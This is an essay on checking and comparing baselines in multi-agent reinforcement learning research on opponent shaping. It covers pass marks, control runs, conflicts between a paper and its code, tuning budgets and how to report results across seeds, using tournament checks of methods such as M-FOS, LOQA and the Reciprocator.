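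Three runs are too few to judge reliably whether a baseline works as reported. If passing requires reaching the published result in at least two of three runs, a baseline that reaches it 70% of the time would fail about 22% of the time, and one that reaches it only 30% of the time would pass about 22% of the time. Requiring five passes out of eight would cut the weaker baseline's chance of passing to about 6%.

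### What the checks found

Lee and colleagues checked most of their baselines before the tournament. These are the main results:

| Baseline and game | Needed to pass | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, IPD | No mark set; published -1.06 | -1.04 | Admitted |
| M-FOS, IPD | -0.51, within 0.1 | -0.48 and -0.47 | Admitted |
| M-FOS, Coin Game | At least 33.2 in 2 of 3 runs | 70.9; 2 of 3 runs passed | Flagged as stronger than published |
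| SHAPER, IPD | At least 3.15 | 2.97; 1 of 3 runs passed | Flagged |
| Reciprocator, IPD | 5 of 8 runs | Printed formula 0 of 8; released code 8 of 8 | Released code admitted |
| Reciprocator, Coin Game | Learner prefers its own coins, controls don't | One control also exceeded the mark | Flagged |
| COALA-PG*, trained on naive learners | Return of at least 0.40 | 1.38 and 1.40 | Admitted to the IPD only |
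| COALA-PG*, mixed training partners | Recovery of at least 0.5 | 0.035 | Not used |
| LOQA, IPD | 2 of 3 runs | Paper's settings 1 of 3; code's settings 0 of 3 | Excluded |
| Advantage Alignment, IPD | Published cooperation rates | 0 of 6 runs | Excluded |

Passing a check shows only that a baseline works in the version and setting the team tested. The LOLA check used exact LOLA, but the tournament used LOLA-OM, so the check can't show whether LOLA-OM's model of its opponent worked.

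Lee and colleagues had to reconstruct COALA-PG* from the original method's paper because its developers released no code. The reconstruction learned to shape naive learners, but it failed when trained with the mixture of partners that the original needed to cooperate with other COALA-PG agents. Its last place in the IPD tournament is therefore weak evidence of how well the cooperative version would perform.

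The reconstruction also learned faster than the published curve when it took the eight optimiser steps per iteration that the paper specifies (four passes over two batches of data). The version entered in the comparison therefore took one step per iteration, which matched the published pace. A baseline should be as strong as possible, so it would have been useful to enter the eight-step version too.

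### When the paper and the code disagree

The Reciprocator's results are the clearest in the table. It failed eight times with the printed formula and passed eight times with the released code, which can hardly be luck. Anyone who had built the Reciprocator from the paper alone would have compared their agent with a baseline that didn't work.

The reproducibility checklist that NeurIPS requires didn't prevent this. Zhou and colleagues answered that their paper includes all the algorithmic details needed to reproduce its main results. They also released their code, which turned out to matter much more than the checklist answer.

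The settings in released code aren't always better than those in the paper, though. LOQA did slightly better with its paper's settings. For SHAPER, the paper's table for the IPD lists a recurrent network of 25 units, 5,000 generations of training and a learning rate of 0.01, while the configuration files have 16 units, 1,000 generations and a learning rate of 0.1. Lee and colleagues used the files, partly because 16 units matches the parameter count given elsewhere in the SHAPER paper.

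That settles the network size but not the length of training. If 5,000 generations was correct, the SHAPER in the tournament was trained for only a fifth of the intended generations, which could explain why it fell short. When a paper and its code conflict, a researcher should run the check with both settings.

### What a failed check means

One team couldn't reproduce one result for LOQA and one for Advantage Alignment. This doesn't show that either method fails, and the details give several reasons for caution.

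The LOQA result to be reproduced is loosely specified. Aghajohari and colleagues give 4,500 training iterations in the text but 7,000 in the caption of the figure that Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce. The difference could matter, because Aghajohari and colleagues also observed that long training makes the policy worse. Once both players nearly always cooperate, the agent sees few defections and becomes less likely to retaliate. The caption also describes a single agent, so one success in three runs may be close to what Aghajohari and colleagues saw.

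Advantage Alignment was harder to check, because no code exists for its IPD experiment. Lee and colleagues first adapted the released code, which was written for other games, and when that failed they rebuilt the method on LOQA's code base. They had not been able to get LOQA itself to work either, so the two failures may have a common cause. Running more seeds would not reveal this, because a mistake in the code would affect all of them.

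The Advantage Alignment paper also doesn't state its payoffs for the IPD. Lee and colleagues did three runs with the usual payoffs and three with 1.5 added to each payoff, which centres them on zero. Adding a constant leaves the dilemma unchanged but can alter early learning. If an agent's value estimates start near zero and every payoff is zero or negative, most actions will at first seem worse than expected. Advantage Alignment's shaping term depends on whether past actions turned out better or worse than expected, so it could initially push learning in the wrong direction.

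There doesn't seem to be a published reply from either method's developers, or an independent re-run. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* uses Advantage Alignment on a much larger problem, which suggests the method can work but doesn't repeat the IPD experiment. The developers of Advantage Alignment ran LOQA successfully in the Coin Game, although several of them had also developed LOQA.

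Both failed checks were in the IPD, but Lee and colleagues excluded the methods from all five games. This matters for LOQA because its most detailed published results are in the Coin Game, where a separate check could have justified including it. Excluding a rival method also benefits the team proposing a new one, even if the team acts in good faith, as Lee and colleagues' decision to publish the failures suggests they did. One remedy is to send the failing code to the original developers before publication and ask what is wrong with it.

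### A control that also passed

In the Reciprocator's Coin Game check, a naive learner had to pick up mostly coins of its own colour when it played a Reciprocator. Its share of own-colour coins had to be at least 52% in three of four runs and average at least 56%. In two control runs, where two naive learners played each other, the share had to stay at or below 52%.

All four runs with a Reciprocator passed, averaging 61.7%. But the controls scored 47.3% and 53.1%, so one of them also passed without a Reciprocator. Lee and colleagues called the check uninformative and flagged the baseline.

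The mark was too close to chance, since two greedy players collect about 50% of their own colour. The two controls also differed by almost 6 percentage points, three times the margin the rule allowed. The Reciprocator's average is well above both controls and may reflect a real effect, but two runs are too few to show how high a naive pair can score by luck.

Equal numbers of test and control runs would have helped. If the Reciprocator made no difference, all four test runs would beat all four controls by chance in only 1 in 70 experiments. With two controls, this would happen in 1 in 15. Without any controls, the Reciprocator would have passed, and nobody would have known that passing was weak evidence that it worked.

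### A baseline that beat its own paper

M-FOS earned 70.9 in the Coin Game check, against the 44.3 that Lu and colleagues had published. A stronger rival sounds like good news for a fair comparison, but the other player's score complicates this:

| Run | M-FOS | Naive learner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 44.3 | -24.6 | 19.6 |
| Re-run with the original code | 70.9 | -75.0 | -4.1 |

Two greedy players would score about zero in total. The published pair scored higher, and Lu and colleagues show the learner picking up more of its own coins as the games went on. In the re-run, the total was slightly negative, so M-FOS gained more by exploiting the learner, and any cooperation disappeared.

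The pass mark required M-FOS to earn a lot and the learner to lose a lot, so a re-run that exploited the learner more heavily than the published version passed easily. That pass mark suits a tournament that ranks agents by their own reward. In a study of inducing cooperation, the re-run would be a worse baseline than the published version, and the check should have had a pass mark for the two agents' total reward or for the learner's share of its own coins.

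### Why M-FOS beats LOLA in one paper and ties in another

Comparing results for the same pairing across papers can reveal problems without any new runs. For example, when M-FOS plays LOLA in the IPD, M-FOS earns -0.73 and LOLA earns -2.09 in the main results of Lu and colleagues. In the round robin of Zhou and colleagues, both players earn -1.02, which is nearly full cooperation.

The game can't explain the difference. Every score that involves neither M-FOS nor the Reciprocator is identical in the two papers to two decimal places, including LOLA's scores against naive learners and M-MAML. That leaves the way each team trained M-FOS, since the main results of Lu and colleagues take the better of PPO and a genetic algorithm for each opponent. Here are both versions beside the scores of Zhou and colleagues:

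| M-FOS against | Lu and colleagues, PPO | Lu and colleagues, genetic algorithm | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | -1.03 / -1.02 | -0.73 / -2.09 | -1.02 / -1.02 |
| M-MAML | -0.84 / -1.52 | -0.67 / -1.86 | -0.81 / -1.56 |
| Naive learner | -0.51 / -2.14 | -0.745 / -1.69 | -0.65 / -1.88 |

Zhou and colleagues don't state how they trained M-FOS. The scores against LOLA and M-MAML are very close to the PPO results, so they probably used PPO, which would explain the tie. PPO doesn't explain the scores against the naive learner, which fall between those of the two versions. If they did use PPO, their M-FOS would have failed the check under the tolerances that Lee and colleagues set, because both players' scores in that match are too far from the published ones.

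How M-FOS is trained also affects LOLA's rank. LOLA came third in the averages calculated earlier from Zhou and colleagues' round robin, with -1.11. Replacing its one match against M-FOS with the genetic algorithm's result would lower that average to -1.38 and put LOLA fourth, behind M-MAML. A reader who saw only one of the papers would have no reason to suspect this.

### Changing the game after the check

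A baseline can pass in its original game and then perform poorly in the game used for the comparison. SHAPER's published IPD results use 100 matches of 100 rounds, while the tournament has 50 matches of 20 rounds. A SHAPER model trained for the longer format scored 3.63 in that format but only 2.67 in the tournament format. Lee and colleagues therefore retrained SHAPER for the shorter format and set the pass mark at 3.15, halfway between those scores. The retrained model averaged 2.97, which missed the pass mark and recovered about 30% of the drop in score.

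This was a sensible way to set a target where no published one existed. It also shows that, for SHAPER, "fell short in the IPD" means the new training didn't make up for enough of the loss, which isn't evidence that the original result was wrong.

The scale of the payoffs causes a similar problem, because a step size that suits one game may be wrong for another. Lee and colleagues rescaled POLA-OM*'s steps according to the gap between the highest and lowest payoff in each game, but they left LOLA-OM's look-ahead step at 1 in all four matrix games. That gap is 2 in Matching Pennies and 5 in the IPD, so LOLA-OM may have been better suited to some of these games than to others.

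Shared code removes many accidental differences, because teams that use it automatically agree on details that papers often omit. Lee and colleagues took their Coin Game from pax, the open code base that Khan and colleagues used for SHAPER. An example of such a detail is that the last of the 16 steps in a pax Coin Game episode gives no reward, so a team that divides the total reward by 16 instead of 15 will report scores about 6% too low. JaxMARL, another open library, offers a wider range of multi-agent games, along with standard learning algorithms.

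A library's version of a game can still differ from the one in a baseline's original code. The M-FOS code gives each player four actions, while pax adds a fifth, staying in place. M-FOS earned 113.6, 105.2 and 75.9 in its three pax runs, all above the 70.9 from the original game. The check used the original game and the tournament used pax, so it would be worth repeating the check in pax with its own control. Shared code can also spread a mistake to every paper that uses it, which is a reason to keep at least one comparison with an independent implementation.

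### Equal tuning

Using a baseline's published settings avoids careless choices, but those settings suit the game in the original paper. In a new game, the baseline hasn't been tuned, while the proposed method has usually been tuned a good deal.

The advantage from extra attempts is easy to underestimate. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each one's score varies across reasonable settings with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the best of 20 settings will on average score 0.19 above the mean, and the best of two 0.06 above. The method with 20 attempts would therefore appear better by 0.13 on average.

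On the larger Coin Game boards, Aghajohari and colleagues raised LOQA's batch size to 2,048 to make its updates less noisy, but they made no similar adjustment for POLA or M-FOS. This gave LOQA, their own method, a small advantage, though it may not explain LOQA's lead.

An equal budget can mean the same number of trial settings for each method or the same total computing time. Methods that are slow to train benefit from the first definition, because they get more computing time, but they get fewer trials under the second, so a paper should state which it used. In either case, the final scores should come from new seeds, because the best trial probably scored well partly by luck.

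### Seeds and intervals

According to the NeurIPS checklist in the paper by Zhou and colleagues, researchers should state what variation their error bars capture and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. They should also avoid symmetric bars when the results are skewed.

Error bars from one team's runs can't show how much a result depends on who implemented the method, and this limitation matters most for re-run baselines. Zhou and colleagues report standard errors below 0.01 in the IPD, yet their M-FOS result against the naive learner differs by at least 0.09 from the results of both published versions.

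Playing more matches doesn't make up for training too few agents. Lee and colleagues have a precise score for each pair of trained agents, but only three to five training runs per trained method. They compute intervals by repeatedly drawing training runs at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the scores. With three runs, one draw in 27, or about 3.7%, consists of the lowest run three times. That is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts off at each end, so the interval for a method's average in one game is the range of its three runs. The true median lies outside the range of three runs a quarter of the time, but outside the range of eight runs less than 1% of the time.

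An average can also hide a run that failed completely. When Lee and colleagues trained M-FOS against itself in the pax Coin Game, the three runs scored 30.0, 26.0 and -3.5, for an average of 17.5. The agents learned to cooperate fairly well in two runs and didn't learn at all in the third, so a paper should report the individual scores.

The M-FOS result in the near-tie with the self-play version of DUOS also came from these runs. The same training had failed its check with the original code, where only one of three runs reached the mark. The two methods' unequal training already made the near-tie weak evidence about how they compare, and this failure makes it weaker.

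### Leaving out a baseline because of another paper

Citing a bad result is the easiest way to exclude a baseline. In 2022, Lu and colleagues left LOLA-DiCE and Meta-MAPG out of the Coin Game, citing work by Yu and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues later cited the same work for the same exclusions. Both papers' exclusions therefore rested on one team's runs, and neither paper added any evidence about the two methods.

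A citation can justify leaving out a baseline if the earlier test used the same game, the same version of the method and a comparable training budget, and if the team that ran the test had first shown that its implementation worked. Otherwise, a short run of the baseline is better, even if the result only goes in an appendix. When a method can't run in the new setting, a close substitute may be possible. In the IPD, Lu and colleagues needed 100 learning updates and Meta-MAPG could handle only seven, so they built M-MAML, which keeps Meta-MAPG's idea but uses exact gradients.

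Later papers could easily cite the failed checks of LOQA and Advantage Alignment in the same way. If a paper left LOQA out of a Coin Game comparison because of these checks, its evidence would be six runs in a different game, and one of those runs passed.
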